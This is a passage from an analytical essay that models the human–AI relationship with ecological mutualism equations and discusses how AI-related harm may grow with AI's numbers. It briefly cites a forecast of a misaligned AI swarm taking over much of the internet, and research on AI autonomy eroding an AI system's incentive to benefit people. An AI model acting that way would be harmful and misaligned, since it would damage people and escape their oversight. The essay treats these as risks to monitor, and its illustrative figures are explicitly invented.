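All four equilibria are stable and both sides stay finite, yet in the last two people fare worse than they would alone, so boundedness does not guarantee mutual benefit. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in simulations where too little or too much governance can lock people into weak benefits. Limiting the harm to people works as well as limiting A. If the harm levelled off in the same way as the benefit, following 0.004A/(1 + 0.01A), the net effect would be positive at every density.

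The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real cost curve. Some harms are already visible. Scientific American reports that low-quality AI submissions take up the time of people who maintain open-source software, and that junior developers who rely too heavily on AI may find it harder to understand and finish the code. These harms probably grow with the amount of AI-written code, unless AI also learns to filter it. Others could grow faster. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sells AI and wants regulation, but his forecast concerns the quantity that matters here, which is how harm grows with AI's numbers and abilities.

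Evidence that the net effect stays positive would have to include people who do not use AI, such as maintainers who have to sort through AI-generated submissions. It would also have to track harm per unit of running compute, which would fall if serious incidents rose more slowly than compute.

### Partners that change, and partners that are not populations

Ecologists can treat b and a as constants for a while because a bee cannot redesign itself to need fewer flowers, but AI developers change their products every few months. Cunningham and colleagues think that each index point adds more to research than it used to, and Lo and Zhao show how growing autonomy can remove an AI system's evolutionary reason to benefit people. Any coefficient for humans and AI therefore holds only for the time it was measured, and a pair well below the threshold this year may be above it the next. This is a serious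 objection to forecasting with these equations, but a weaker one to using them to decide what to monitor, because changes in the coefficients can be measured.

The other problem is that AI's growth is decided by the firms that buy the chips, the investors who lend the money and the governments that license the power stations. They may gain from more AI at densities where people on average lose, so nothing automatically pulls A back to 73, or even to 200. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even though no single firm is. Similarly, the thirteen mutualists run away together although every pair among them would be stable. A regulator who checked each company separately and found every loop below 1 could miss amplification across the field.
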